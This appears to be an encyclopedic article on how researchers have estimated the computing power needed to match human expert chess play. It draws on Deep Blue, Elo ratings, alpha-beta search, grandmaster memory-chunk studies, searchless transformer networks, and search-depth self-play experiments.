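# Estimating the computing power needed to match human expert performance

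## What is being estimated, and how expert performance and computing power are measured

Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power a machine needs to perform a skilled task as well as a human expert, often to forecast when machines would reach that level. They have made such estimates for board games, for vision and driving, and for the human brain as a whole. Chess is the best-documented case because the game has fixed rules, its players have numerical ratings, and programmers have recorded the speed of their chess programs for decades. The question of how fast a computer must be to play as well as the world champion has at least three answers, which can differ widely.

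One measure of the computing power needed to match human experts is how much a machine used when it first did so. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) estimates that an ordinary computer would need to run about 8 trillion instructions a second to do the same. Hsu, who designed the machine's chips, did not regard that speed as a minimum. More software work could have made the system two to four times faster, but the team worked on its chess knowledge instead.

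Another quantity one can estimate is the computing power a given program needs to play at the champion's level. This estimate changes whenever someone writes a better program. Regan writes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that off-the-shelf computers reached championship-quality play not long after Deep Blue's retirement, and smartphones a few years after that. Estimates that start from the brain are usually of this kind too. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second are enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software.

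Nobody knows the least computing power that any program would need to match expert chess players. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, pointed out that a program could play perfectly by looking a single move ahead if its judgement of the resulting positions were good enough. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described a player that would need even less calculation, a "dictionary" with the correct move for every possible position. Looking up a move takes almost no calculation, but the dictionary would need roughly 10⁴³ entries. A minimum is therefore meaningful only with some limit on memory, and Carlsmith rules out giant look-up tables in his own estimates.

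A win over the board shows that the machine had enough computing power, so the minimum needed is at most that amount. A loss shows much less, because a better program might have won on the same hardware. Carlsmith notes the same asymmetry for the brain, where it is easier to show that some amount of computing is enough than that it is strictly required.

### What counts as matching an expert

The phrase "as well as the world champion" is as vague as "how fast". A machine can match an expert in one game, over a match, in its rating, or in the average quality of its work on many tasks, and these standards take different amounts of computing power to meet.

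Winning a single game is the easiest standard for a computer to meet, particularly if the game is fast. Hsu dates the first computer win over a grandmaster to 1977, in a blitz game with five minutes per player. The first such win at tournament speed came 11 years later. A PC program beat Viswanathan Anand, then second in the world rankings, by 4.5 to 1.5 at blitz and other shortened time limits, but lost to him by 1.5 to 0.5 at regulation speed. The definition of expert performance should therefore include the time limit. Hindustan Times' *Gukesh vs vs Sindarov live updates, World Chess Championship Game 1* (2026) reports that the current title match allows 120 minutes for the first 40 moves, or three minutes a move. Deep Blue could examine about 36 billion positions in three minutes. A machine a tenth as fast would need half an hour for the same search.

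A match is harder for a program because its human opponent can adapt. In 1984 the program Cray Blitz lost 4–0 to David Levy, an international master of comparable strength who exploited its typical weaknesses. Deep Blue and Kasparov were tied after four games of their first match in 1996, but Kasparov easily won the last two. Hsu concluded that speed alone was not enough, and he prioritized chess knowledge over speed for the 1997 machine.

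Ratings average over many opponents. In the Elo system, which chess and several other sports use, only the difference between two ratings matters. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by D points, the expected share of the points for the higher-rated player is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 200 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 0.76, and the conversion table of the International Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), has the same value.

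An estimator who writes "the world champion" has to say which one or, better, name a rating, because champions differ in strength and are not always the highest-rated players. Gukesh Dommaraju, the champion, went into the 2026 title match rated 2710, and the challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, was rated 2782. The 72-point difference gives Sindarov an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.18)), or about 0.60. Gukesh ranked only 26th in the world. The highest-rated player on the December list was Magnus Carlsen with 2804, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026). A machine with Kasparov's peak rating of 2851 would have an expected score of 69 per cent against Gukesh.

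Ratings also need many games, and machines have played few against strong humans. Regan estimates that notable human–computer games under tournament conditions over 40 years number in the low hundreds, with at most a dozen for any major version of a machine. He therefore rated players by their moves, judging each move against the analysis of a strong later program. This method rates Deep Blue's play in the 1997 match at 2850 ± 190 and Kasparov's at 2585 ± 260. Even this match, the best-known result in computer chess, gives only a rough estimate of the machine's strength. The 265-point gap is smaller than the combined uncertainty, which is about 320 points if the two errors are independent.

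For work that has no opponent, the usual standard is an average score over a set of tasks. A small example from chess is a test by Ivan Bratko and Daniel Kopec, which has twelve tactical positions and twelve strategic ones. Regan reports that human scores ranged from 2 to 21 out of 24 and corresponded clearly to the players' ratings. By the time he wrote, programs solved the tactical positions instantly, but the strategic ones remained a challenge. A machine and a person with the same total may therefore have quite different abilities, which can't be seen from the average.

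### How a program searches a game

Most chess estimates count the positions a program examines when choosing a move. The program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those, which builds a tree of positions. One move by one player is called a ply. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) traces the word to Arthur Samuel's 1959 paper on machine learning. A 12-ply search looks six moves ahead for each side. The branching factor is the average number of continuations at each ply. Hsu and colleagues put it at about 38 for a typical chess position, while Shannon used 30 and Marsland 35.

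No program can follow this tree to the end of the game. Shannon assumed 30 possible moves at each turn and 40 moves a side, and estimated 10¹²⁰ variations. A machine that calculated one variation every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. So the program stops at some depth and scores the positions there with an evaluation function, a rule that involves no further search. Shannon's illustrative version gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracted half a point for each pawn with a structural weakness, and added a tenth of a point for each legal move. The score was the difference between the two sides' totals.

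The program uses these scores to choose a move by working backwards with the minimax rule. At the opponent's turn, it assumes the opponent will make the reply that is worst for the program. At its own turn, it chooses the move with the highest resulting score. In Shannon's small example, the program has three possible moves and the opponent has three replies to each, which makes nine end positions. The worst replies to the three moves give scores of +1, −7 and −6, so the program plays the move worth +1.

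Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move with less work. Suppose the program has scored all three replies to its first move and found that the move is worth +1. The first reply it tries to the second move scores −7. The opponent could always choose that reply, so the second move is worth at most −7, and the program drops it without scoring the other two replies. It drops the third move in the same way after one reply scores −6, so it scores five positions instead of nine.

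With W moves at every position and a depth of D ply, the smallest number of end positions that alpha-beta can get away with is

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets round D/2 up and down to a whole number. Marsland credits the most elegant proof to Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore. For W = 3 and D = 2 the formula gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, as above. For large trees the count is close to the square root of the full one, so each ply multiplies the work by about 6 (the square root of 38) instead of 38. At 12 ply the full tree has about 9 × 10¹⁸ end positions and the smallest alpha-beta tree about 6 billion. At 200 million positions a second that is the difference between some 1,400 years and 30 seconds.

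Alpha-beta's saving depends on trying good moves early. Hsu notes that if the program tries the worst moves first, alpha-beta searches as large a tree as plain minimax. Later programs also use methods beyond alpha-beta. Regan describes a heuristic that searches less promising moves to a smaller depth, which can bring the branching factor under 2 at some risk of overlooking a good move. Unlike an exhaustive search, a twelve-ply search with this heuristic does not follow every move to twelve ply, so a calculation that multiplies by six for every ply does not apply to it.

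A score taken halfway through a trade of queens is meaningless, so chess programs follow captures past the normal search depth until the position is quiet. Hsu cites an early measurement in which this quiescence search was worth four ply of ordinary depth. It usually multiplies the number of positions searched by two to four, whereas four more ordinary ply can multiply it by up to a thousand. A programmer who knew about quiescence search therefore needed far less hardware to reach the same playing strength.

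### Units of computing power

Positions per second is the natural unit for a game program, but it cannot be used to compare programs, because one may do far more work on each position than another. Older estimates mostly use MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and newer ones use FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second). A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers.

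Deep Blue's computing power has been given in both instructions and floating-point operations per second. Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what a Deep Blue chip did for each position. At 200 million positions a second, this makes 8 trillion instructions a second, or 8 million MIPS. This calculation treats Hsu's upper limit as the average; if the average were 10,000, the result would be 2 million MIPS. Using the machine's theoretical peak speed, about five times its sustained speed, would give a third figure. Wikipedia lists Deep Blue at 11.38 billion FLOP/s, a number about 700 times smaller than the 8 trillion instructions a second based on Hsu's estimate. The Wikipedia figure excludes the chess chips, which examined more than 99 per cent of the positions.

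These numbers cannot be converted into one another at a fixed rate. Regan describes how modern chess programs store the board as 64-bit integers and find moves by logical operations on them. Such programs do little floating-point arithmetic, so a computer's FLOP/s rating is a poor guide to how well they will run on it. The number of instructions needed for a task also varies by processor. Newer processors can count the occupied squares in one of these integers with a single instruction, while processors without that instruction need several. Carlsmith adds that memory and the speed of moving data are often the bottleneck in AI work. His estimates assume that both are adequate, and he warns against reading them as claims about which actual computers would be sufficient.

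### Running compute and training compute

The figures so far measure running compute, the computing power a finished system uses while it performs the task. A system that learns also requires training compute, the total computation used to produce it. Running compute is normally given as a rate, in FLOP/s, and training compute as a total, in FLOP, and the two can differ enormously in scale. In Carlsmith's example, the image-recognition network ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. On a processor that sustained 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the classification would take a ten-thousandth of a second and the training a little over a day.

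Training took little computing for the chess machines of the 1980s. Hsu and colleagues tuned the 120 or so parameters in the evaluation function of Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, by fitting them to 900 master games, and their faster method took a few days of computing. Human programmers wrote most of the rest of the program. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the company DeepMind, instead learned from about 5 million games against itself. For a system like that, an estimate of running compute covers the hardware the finished player needs but not what it takes to produce it. Carlsmith observes that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make. An estimate that includes training compute therefore measures at least part of the difficulty of writing the program.

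### The steps of an estimate

The methods use different evidence but follow the same steps. The estimator first defines the target by choosing the expert, the time limit, the measure of success, and whether to estimate a sufficient amount of computing power or the minimum. The estimator then starts from something known, such as the rating of an existing program at a known speed, the number of patterns an expert remembers, or a part of the brain whose function a computer can already approximate. The estimator scales this up to the target using a rule that may hold only over the tested range, then converts the result into MIPS or FLOP/s.

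The last step is to state the error range. Most of these steps are multiplied together, so their errors multiply too. If the search has to go two ply deeper than expected, at six times the work per ply, the requirement rises 36-fold. If the work per position is also uncertain by a factor of 10, the two errors combine to a factor of 360 if they fall in the same direction, or about 70 either way if they are independent.

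## Counting what an expert searches and remembers

A grandmaster examines far fewer than 200 million positions a second, so one way to estimate the computing power needed for expert chess is to count the positions the player examines before choosing a move and the patterns the player remembers. Multiplying the number of positions by the work done on each gives the amount of calculation, and multiplying the number of patterns by the size of each gives the memory. Psychologists have made both counts for chess. The results are far below the figures for chess computers, largely because they leave out the work the brain does to recognise what matters in a position.

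### How many moves a grandmaster examines

Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and strong chess player, ran the best-known experiments between 1938 and 1943. He gave players an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. De Groot (1965), in *Thought and Choice in Chess*, compared five grandmasters, including the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe, with five experts, who were good players below master level. These are the averages for one position:

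| | Grandmasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken (minutes) | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Greatest depth (ply) | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Moves mentioned in all | 35.0 | 30.8 |
| Moves mentioned per minute | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| De Groot's score for the chosen move | 8.2 | 5.2 |

The grandmasters and experts looked about equally far ahead and mentioned a similar number of moves. The grandmasters each mentioned 20 to 76 moves, and the experts 16 to 61. But four of the five grandmasters chose moves that would almost certainly have won the game, and none of the five experts did.

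Deep Blue would have examined about 115 billion positions in 9.6 minutes, or more than 3 billion for every move a grandmaster mentioned. The human count is somewhat too low, because it includes only what players put into words, and Alekhine did little more than summarize his thoughts. Herbert Simon and Jonathan Schaeffer later wrote that a grandmaster seldom examines more than 100 continuations.

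Later research has weakened the finding that strong and weak players search equally. In *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, Chassy and Gobet (2011) repeat the psychologist Dennis Holding's objection that de Groot's weaker players were already some 600 Elo points above the average player, which may have hidden a difference. Studies that included even weaker players consistently found that stronger players search more. Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) found that skilled players also planned further ahead in a simpler board game.

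The amount of search also depends on the position. Campitelli and Gobet found that strong masters given very complex positions searched far more than those in previous studies, sometimes ten times as much. Chassy and Gobet conclude that experts rely mostly on recognition when the position is simple or time is short, and otherwise search extensively. An estimate should therefore allow for perhaps 350 moves instead of 35. Deep Blue would still have examined over 300 million positions for each of those moves.

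### What a grandmaster remembers

De Groot suspected that the grandmasters' advantage came from what they saw in the first few seconds. He showed players positions from little-known master games for 2 to 15 seconds and asked them to reproduce the positions from memory. Euwe and de Groot himself, who represented the masters, each scored 93 per cent of the possible points. An expert scored 68 per cent and a weaker player 51 per cent. De Groot tested only one player of each class, but the gap between master and expert was large.

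Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested whether these results simply meant that masters have better memories by using random positions as well as real ones. A master, a good amateur (a "class A" player) and a beginner looked at each position for five seconds. For real middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master correctly put back about 16 pieces from memory, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had with real positions.

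Later studies found that strong players do have a small advantage with random positions. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* describes a meta-analysis by Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet of 45 studies on experts' memory for random material in chess and other fields. The advantage fits Chase and Simon's explanation, because a player who knows more patterns will more often recognize one that has arisen by chance.

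Chase and Simon explained this recall by proposing that a master remembers groups of pieces, which they called chunks. People can hold only a few items in short-term memory. If a master recalls 20 pieces and has room for about five items, each item must stand for four or five pieces. A castled king with the pawns in front of it is a typical chunk. Chase and Simon used pauses to find where one chunk ended and the next began. When players copied a position they could still see, they seldom paused for more than two seconds between pieces placed after a single glance. In the memory test, Chase and Simon therefore counted pieces placed less than two seconds apart as one chunk.

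### How a simulation led to 50,000 chunks

The estimate of how many chunks a master knows comes from MAPP, a computer program Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote in 1973 to simulate the memory experiment. MAPP used a discrimination net, a branching series of tests that leads from a group of pieces to a matching pattern in memory. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the program picked out a conspicuous piece and sorted the pieces around it through the net. If it found a familiar chunk, it put a label for that chunk in short-term memory. It repeated this until no conspicuous pieces remained or it had seven labels. To rebuild the position, it used the labels to look up the pieces in each chunk and their squares.

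With the patterns it had learned, MAPP recalled about as many pieces as a class A player, a good amateur. Simon and Gilmartin then estimated that it would need 10,000 to 100,000 patterns to recall as much as a master, a range that later writers usually shorten to 50,000. Nobody has counted the chunks in a master's memory, and Gobet's *Chunks* describes the figure as the product of simulations and mathematical extrapolation.

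The range is wide because recall improves slowly as the number of chunks grows. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, ran a later simulation with up to 70,000 chunks and found that its results closely followed the formula

recall = a + b × log(number of chunks).

A small error in measuring the master's recall therefore produces a large error in the estimated number of chunks. Suppose ten times as many chunks add 20 percentage points to recall. Chase and Simon's master averaged 62 per cent on one set of real positions and 81 per cent on another. That 19-point difference would correspond to a factor of nine in the number of chunks, almost the whole range from 10,000 to 100,000.

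### Holding's objections and later counts

Holding argued that 50,000 chunks was much too high and that as few as 2,500 might explain the results. If a player uses the same chunk for a pattern of white pieces and the same pattern in black, the number falls by half. It falls much further if the player can also recognise the pattern anywhere on the board.

Gobet and Simon used mirror images to test whether players' chunks include the location of the chess pieces. A position reflected left to right has the same attacks and defences as the original, but its pieces are on different squares. If chunks did not include location, players should remember both versions equally well. The 25 players saw each position for five seconds. Reflection reduced the masters' recall from 77 to 63 per cent, the experts' from 50 to 39 per cent and the class A players' from 35 to 28 per cent. The average loss was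 10.3 percentage points, compared with 11.4 in a simulation where every chunk had a fixed location.

This is good evidence against the idea that players can recognise a chunk anywhere on the board, and Gobet and Simon conclude that 50,000 is not excessive. Their evidence on colour is weaker. Reflecting a position from top to bottom, which exchanges White's patterns with Black's, made no reliable difference to the players' performance. It changed the simulation's performance by only about two percentage points, even though the program's chunks included colour. The experiment was therefore unlikely to detect whether players store the two colours separately, and the true number might still be 25,000.

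Holding also thought that the chunk theory neglected search. In one of his experiments, stronger players were no better at recalling random positions, but they were better at searching them for the best move. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, reply that players also recognise patterns in the positions they imagine while looking ahead, so a memory test on the position on the board leaves out much of the recognition they use. They accept two of his other criticisms, that players store information in long-term memory faster than the original theory allowed and that their chunks are larger. Chase and Simon's players had picked up pieces by hand, which limited how many they could place in quick succession. When players used a computer instead, masters and grandmasters had chunks of up to 17 pieces on average.

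The revised theory adds templates, which are large chunks with gaps for details that vary from game to game. It also comes with higher chunk counts. In *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, Gobet and Simon show a template from a simulation with 300,000 chunks. Their program needs about eight seconds to learn a chunk, so 50,000 would take 111 hours and 300,000 would take 667. Serious players practise for thousands of hours, so learning time does not rule out either number.

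Chassy and Gobet used 76,562 games played in 2008 to estimate that masters also memorise about 100,000 opening moves. They assumed that the first player to leave the known opening moves had known them up to that point, and calculated the total from the length of these sequences and the number of alternatives at each move.

### From chunks to computer memory

To convert chunks into computer memory, the estimator needs a size for each one. Chess has six kinds of piece, two colours and 64 squares, which makes 768 combinations. Ten bits are enough to specify one of them, so a chunk of five pieces takes 50 bits. A suggested move takes another 12 bits, six for the starting square and six for the ending square. With some room for links to other chunks, the total is about 100 bits. A master's 50,000 chunks would then take 5 million bits, or 625 kilobytes.

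Holding's 2,500 chunks would take about 31 kilobytes. With the same allowance for moves and links, 300,000 chunks of 17 pieces each would take about 8 megabytes. The 100,000 opening moves would add 150 kilobytes at 12 bits each. These estimates are probably too high, because the pieces in real positions are fairly predictable. Balkenhol (1994) needed an average of only 79 bits to encode a realistic position, compared with 250 bits for 25 pieces at ten bits each.

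Such a calculation covers only the kinds of knowledge that someone has counted. *Information content of chess positions* (1977) was an early attempt to measure how much a chess player knows. It distinguishes between what players learn from books and what they learn at the board, and warns that any result depends on questionable assumptions. A player's judgement of which side has the better position may also rest on knowledge that a memory test does not detect.

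Alan Turing had made a similar estimate for conversation in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). His imitation game requires a machine to pass for a human in a written exchange. Turing cited estimates of 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits for the storage capacity of the brain, favoured the lower values, and believed that only a small fraction was used for higher thinking. He said he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. That is 200 times the figure for 50,000 chess chunks and half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He thought the machines of 1950 were probably fast enough already, so he saw programming as the main remaining problem.

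### The work inside each act of recognition

No computer beat a grandmaster at tournament speed until 1988, and the machines that did so relied on searching enormous numbers of positions. Yet the chess counts also seem to imply that much earlier computers were fast enough. If each test in a discrimination net has two outcomes, 16 tests are enough to pick out one of 50,000 chunks. A player's eyes fixate about 20 points in five seconds, so recognising the chunks in one position would take about 320 tests. Doing this for 100 positions would take 32,000 tests, which a computer of the late 1950s could have done well within the three minutes available for a tournament move. Large computers of the mid-1970s also had enough memory for 50,000 chunks.

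This history alone does not prove the estimate wrong. The estimate is weak because the 320 tests only find patterns that match the board, which is enough to rebuild a position from memory. To choose a move, a player also has to judge how all the patterns on the board affect one another, and whether a usually good move works in this position. De Groot's experts mentioned almost as many moves as the grandmasters did but judged them less well. Counting the moves does not measure how much computation that judgement takes.

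### Chess networks that do not search

Neural networks that play chess without search make it possible to quantify this work. Such a network takes a position, performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and outputs either a score for a move or a preference among all the legal moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained networks with up to 270 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned. For training data, they took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used the chess program Stockfish 16 to score every legal move in each position. The largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess.

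That rating is not comparable with Kasparov's 2851, because Lichess rates a different group of players from FIDE. The result also shows grandmaster strength only at blitz. A longer time limit would not help the network, because it does the same amount of arithmetic however much time it has.

The operations per move follow from the size of the network. For each symbol of input, a network of this type does about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. A position takes about 80 symbols, so one evaluation requires

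2 × 270 million × 80 ≈ 4.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.

The network evaluates each legal move separately. With 38 legal moves, it needs about 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP to choose one.

The network thus makes about 38 evaluations per move, close to the 35 moves that de Groot's grandmasters mentioned. Each evaluation takes about a million times as many operations as the 40,000 instructions Hsu allowed for a position in Deep Blue. But Deep Blue did the equivalent of 1.4 × 10¹⁵ instructions in three minutes, roughly 900 times the network's total operations for one move. The comparison is rough because it compares instructions with FLOP and tournament play with blitz.

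The network also needs much more memory than the chunk count implies. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes up 540 megabytes, almost 900 times as much as 50,000 chunks.

Later networks play this well with less computation, or better with the same amount. *Stop Regressing* (2024) used the same data and network sizes but changed how the network represented Stockfish's scores during training. On 10,000 chess puzzles, this closed the gap with a version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, that used 400 simulations of search per move. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) improved the way a network represents relations between squares. Its design matched the earlier grandmaster-level networks in playing strength and puzzle solving with a thirtieth of the computation. A thirtieth of the figure above would be about 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per move.

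*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines another efficient network, BT4, from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero. BT4 has 15 layers with a width of 1,024 and takes 64 inputs, one for each square. If the layers have the usual proportions, they contain about 190 million parameters. One pass through the network gives a preference for every legal move, so choosing a move takes about 2 × 190 million × 64, or 2.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. The network of Ruoss and colleagues needs nearly 70 times as much.

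The 2026 paper calls BT4 grandmaster-level without search, but its test against a human is weak evidence for that. BT4 won all five games against a player rated above 2100. If every game ended in a win or a loss, a player rated 2500 would have about a 62 per cent chance of winning all five against a 2100-rated opponent, and a player rated 2300 would have about a 25 per cent chance.

If BT4 is as strong as the paper says, the speed of 1970s computers was not the main obstacle to grandmaster chess. BT4 would need about 130 million FLOP/s to choose a move in three minutes. The Cray-1 supercomputer of 1976 had a peak speed of 160 million FLOP/s, but its 8 megabytes of memory were far too little for BT4's parameters, which would take 190 megabytes even at 8 bits each.

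The computation in one network evaluation can also stand in for the figure missing from the human-based estimate. Suppose a grandmaster examines 35 to 350 positions in 9.6 minutes and does as much work on each as BT4 does in one pass. The total is 8 × 10¹¹ to 8 × 10¹² FLOP, or about 1.5 to 15 billion FLOP/s. This is hundreds to thousands of times less than Deep Blue's 8 trillion instructions a second, and even further below Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The estimate could be too high, since BT4 may already play at grandmaster level with a single pass, or too low if a grandmaster judges positions better than BT4 does.

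These networks need little computation during a game partly because their training data came from programs that had already done the searching. Stockfish would have needed about 8,864 days on a single processor to score the moves for Ruoss and colleagues, or roughly a twentieth of a second for each of 15 billion scores. BT4 belongs to a family of networks trained on games that the program played against itself with search. Human experts also benefit from earlier search. Chassy and Gobet describe opening knowledge as "compiled search", because a player can learn in a short time what many others took decades to work out.

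## Extrapolating chess strength from search depth

Before anyone could train a strong chess network, researchers estimated the speed of a champion machine from the programs they already had. They took a program's rating, measured how many points it gained by searching one ply deeper, and worked out how many more ply it needed to match the world champion. If the champion is G points ahead, each ply adds g points, and each ply multiplies the work by b, the program has to run

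b^(G/g)

times faster. Because g is in the exponent, a moderate error in it changes the answer enormously. With a gap of 800 points and six times the work per ply, a gain of 200 points per ply means a machine about 1,300 times faster. A gain of 100 points per ply means one 1.7 million times faster.

### The Belle experiments

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, pioneered the measurement of this gain. He used Belle, a chess machine that he and Joe Condon had built at Bell Laboratories, and had it play against itself. The two sides were identical except that one searched a ply deeper. In one match of 20 games, Belle at 3 ply scored 4 points against Belle at 4 ply, so the deeper version's share of the points was 0.8. Turning the Elo formula around gives the rating difference for a share S:

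D = 400 × log₁₀(S / (1 − S)).

For S = 0.8 the difference is 241 points.

Thompson's matches covered 3 to 8 ply. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) gives the average gain as 246 points per ply, with no decline at greater depth. Condon and Thompson then had every version from 4 to 9 ply play every other version, for a total of 300 games. The average gain fell to 217 points per ply, and the last few ply seemed to add less than the earlier ones. Regan places the decline beyond 7 ply, while Heinz sees a slight hint of it from 6 ply on.

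Condon and Thompson compared their results with a rule of thumb from the computer scientist Monty Newborn, that doubling a program's speed adds 100 rating points. If each extra ply takes 5.5 times the work, or about two and a half doublings, the rule predicts roughly 250 points per ply. Belle's rating rose as the rule predicts from 4 to 6 ply, and more slowly after that. In the Computer History Museum's *Thompson, Ken oral history* (2005), Thompson recalled that the curve was levelling off, but that his measurements came from its steep part and he could not tell where it would flatten. He roughly calculated that a machine searching 12 or 13 ply would be world class.

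Matches of 20 games are too short to settle where the curve flattens. Heinz calculates the standard error of a score as √(S(1 − S)/n) for n games, which is 0.093 if the deeper version scores 15.5 points out of 20. The 95 per cent range for its true share of the points is then 0.59 to 0.96, which corresponds to an advantage of 65 to 540 rating points. The average over all the matches is much more reliable, so the experiments are fair evidence that a ply was worth about 200 points to Belle over the range Thompson tested. But an extrapolation to 14 ply depends on whether the ninth ply was worth less than the fifth, and the experiments are poor evidence on that question.

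Other researchers repeated the experiment with their own programs. Heinz lists these results:

| Program | Year | Average gain in points | Games per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | 1982 | 246 per ply | 20 |
| Belle | 1983 | 217 per ply | 20 |
| TechMate | 1988 | 156 per doubling of time | 32 or more |
| Hitech | 1990 | 195 per ply | 16 |
| Lotech | 1990 | 232 per ply | 16 |
| Zugzwang | 1994 | 109 per doubling of speed | 50 |
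| Phoenix | 1996 | 228 per ply | 20 |
| The Turk | 1997 | about 200 per ply | 80 |

If each extra ply takes six times the work, Zugzwang's gain of 109 points per doubling would be about 280 points per ply. Searching deeper made all of these programs much better at beating their own shallower versions. But Heinz concluded that none of the experiments had enough games to show whether the gain was constant, and he estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games.

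### From a rating gap to a speed

Simon and Schaeffer describe the calculation using figures from the 1970s. The best programs were about 900 points below the world champion. At 250 points per ply, the gap was 3.6 ply, or about 4. Each ply took four to eight times as much computing, so a program needed to run 256 to 4,096 times faster (4⁴ to 8⁴). Without rounding 3.6 up to 4, the upper figure would be only about 1,800.

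They later put the gain above a rating of 2200 at 100 points per ply. For a program rated 1800 and a champion rated 2700, the first 400 points still take 1.6 ply, but the last 500 take 5 ply instead of 2. The total of 6.6 ply requires 4^6.6 to 8^6.6 times the original speed, or about 9,000 to 900,000 times. The upper estimate is more than 200 times higher than before, although only the gain above 2200 has changed.

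Belle searched about 8 ply and passed a rating of 2200 in 1983. As a rough estimate, it would have needed 10 ply to reach 2700 if each extra ply added 250 points, or 13 ply if each added 100. The second figure agrees with Thompson's own guess of 12 or 13.

### Three forecasts of the limits of search

Jim Gillogly, who wrote the chess program TECH, put the theoretical limit on its search depth at about 13 ply in *Re: Limitations of Brute-Force Programs* (Gillogly, 1981), a newsgroup message about his earlier dissertation work. Reaching that depth would take around 400,000 processors working in parallel, and he recalled that with more of them the speed of light would become a constraint. TECH had to run 25 times faster to search two ply deeper, or five times faster per ply, so 400,000 processors would add 8 ply if none of their work were wasted. Gillogly thought his limit was probably similar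 to Thompson's figure of 11 ply, because Belle did more work on each final position.

Gillogly had no good estimate of the rating at 13 ply because his data came from TECH, a weak player, and he expected the gain from extra time to shrink a few rating classes higher up. Adding half an hour to TECH's time limit of 120 minutes for 50 moves raised its rating by about 80 points. That is about 250 points per doubling of time, two and a half times Newborn's figure.

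By 1990, Deep Thought searched 750,000 positions a second and performed at a rating above 2600 against human opponents. Hsu and colleagues planned a successor with 1,000 chips, each searching at least three million positions a second. They expected the whole system to examine more than a billion positions a second, about a third of the chips' combined speed. A billion is about 1,330 times 750,000, enough to search four ply deeper if each extra ply takes six times the work. At 200 points per ply, that would raise Deep Thought's rating from 2600 to 3400, as Hsu and colleagues projected.

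They expected the machine to search 14 or 15 ply in most positions, and 30 to 60 ply where one side's moves were forced. The estimate for most positions was optimistic. At a billion positions a second, the machine would examine 180 billion in three minutes, but even the smallest alpha-beta tree of 14 ply, with 38 moves at each position, has about 230 billion end positions. Hash tables, which store positions already searched, would have reduced the work somewhat.

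A rating of 3400 would have been 500 points above Kasparov's record, giving the machine an expected score of 95 per cent against him. Hsu and colleagues believed that speed alone would make the machine a serious challenger and that other improvements would let it win, perhaps as soon as 1992. Kasparov told them that a machine of this speed might beat most grandmasters, but not Karpov or himself, because the very best players would prepare to exploit its weaknesses.

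*Speculation* (Robinson, 1995) makes a similar projection from Deep Thought but predicts a much smaller gain. It allows a factor of 30 for faster chips and 250 for parallel processing, which would take a machine from 500,000 to 3.75 billion positions a second within five years. It then extrapolates Thompson's results to 40 points per doubling above a rating of 2500 and arrives at a rating near 3000. This is 400 points below the projection for the machine Hsu and colleagues planned, even though the hypothetical machine is almost four times as fast, mostly because the 3400 projection had a gain of about 77 points per doubling.

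### Berliner's case for knowledge

In the same year, Hans Berliner and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University concluded, contrary to Hsu, that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce play at world championship level in the foreseeable future. In their abstract, which Regan quotes, they warned that projections of the gain from deeper search had repeatedly been too high.

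Their evidence came from their chess machine Hitech and a simplified version called Lotech. Lotech's evaluation function considered material, the central placement of pieces and pawn structure, but left out king safety and other specific knowledge. Both programs played at every depth from 4 to 9 ply, with 16 games between each pair of versions. The computer-chess programmer Robert Hyatt posted the full results in a newsgroup discussion, *Suggested chess experiment* (Arsenault, 1999).

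Lotech did not catch up with Hitech as both programs searched deeper, which it should have done if depth could replace knowledge. When both searched to the same depth, Hitech scored 12 points out of 16 at 4, 5 and 6 ply, 13 at 7 ply, and 13.5 at 8 and 9 ply. Sixteen games at each depth are too few to show that the advantage grew, but there is no sign that it shrank.

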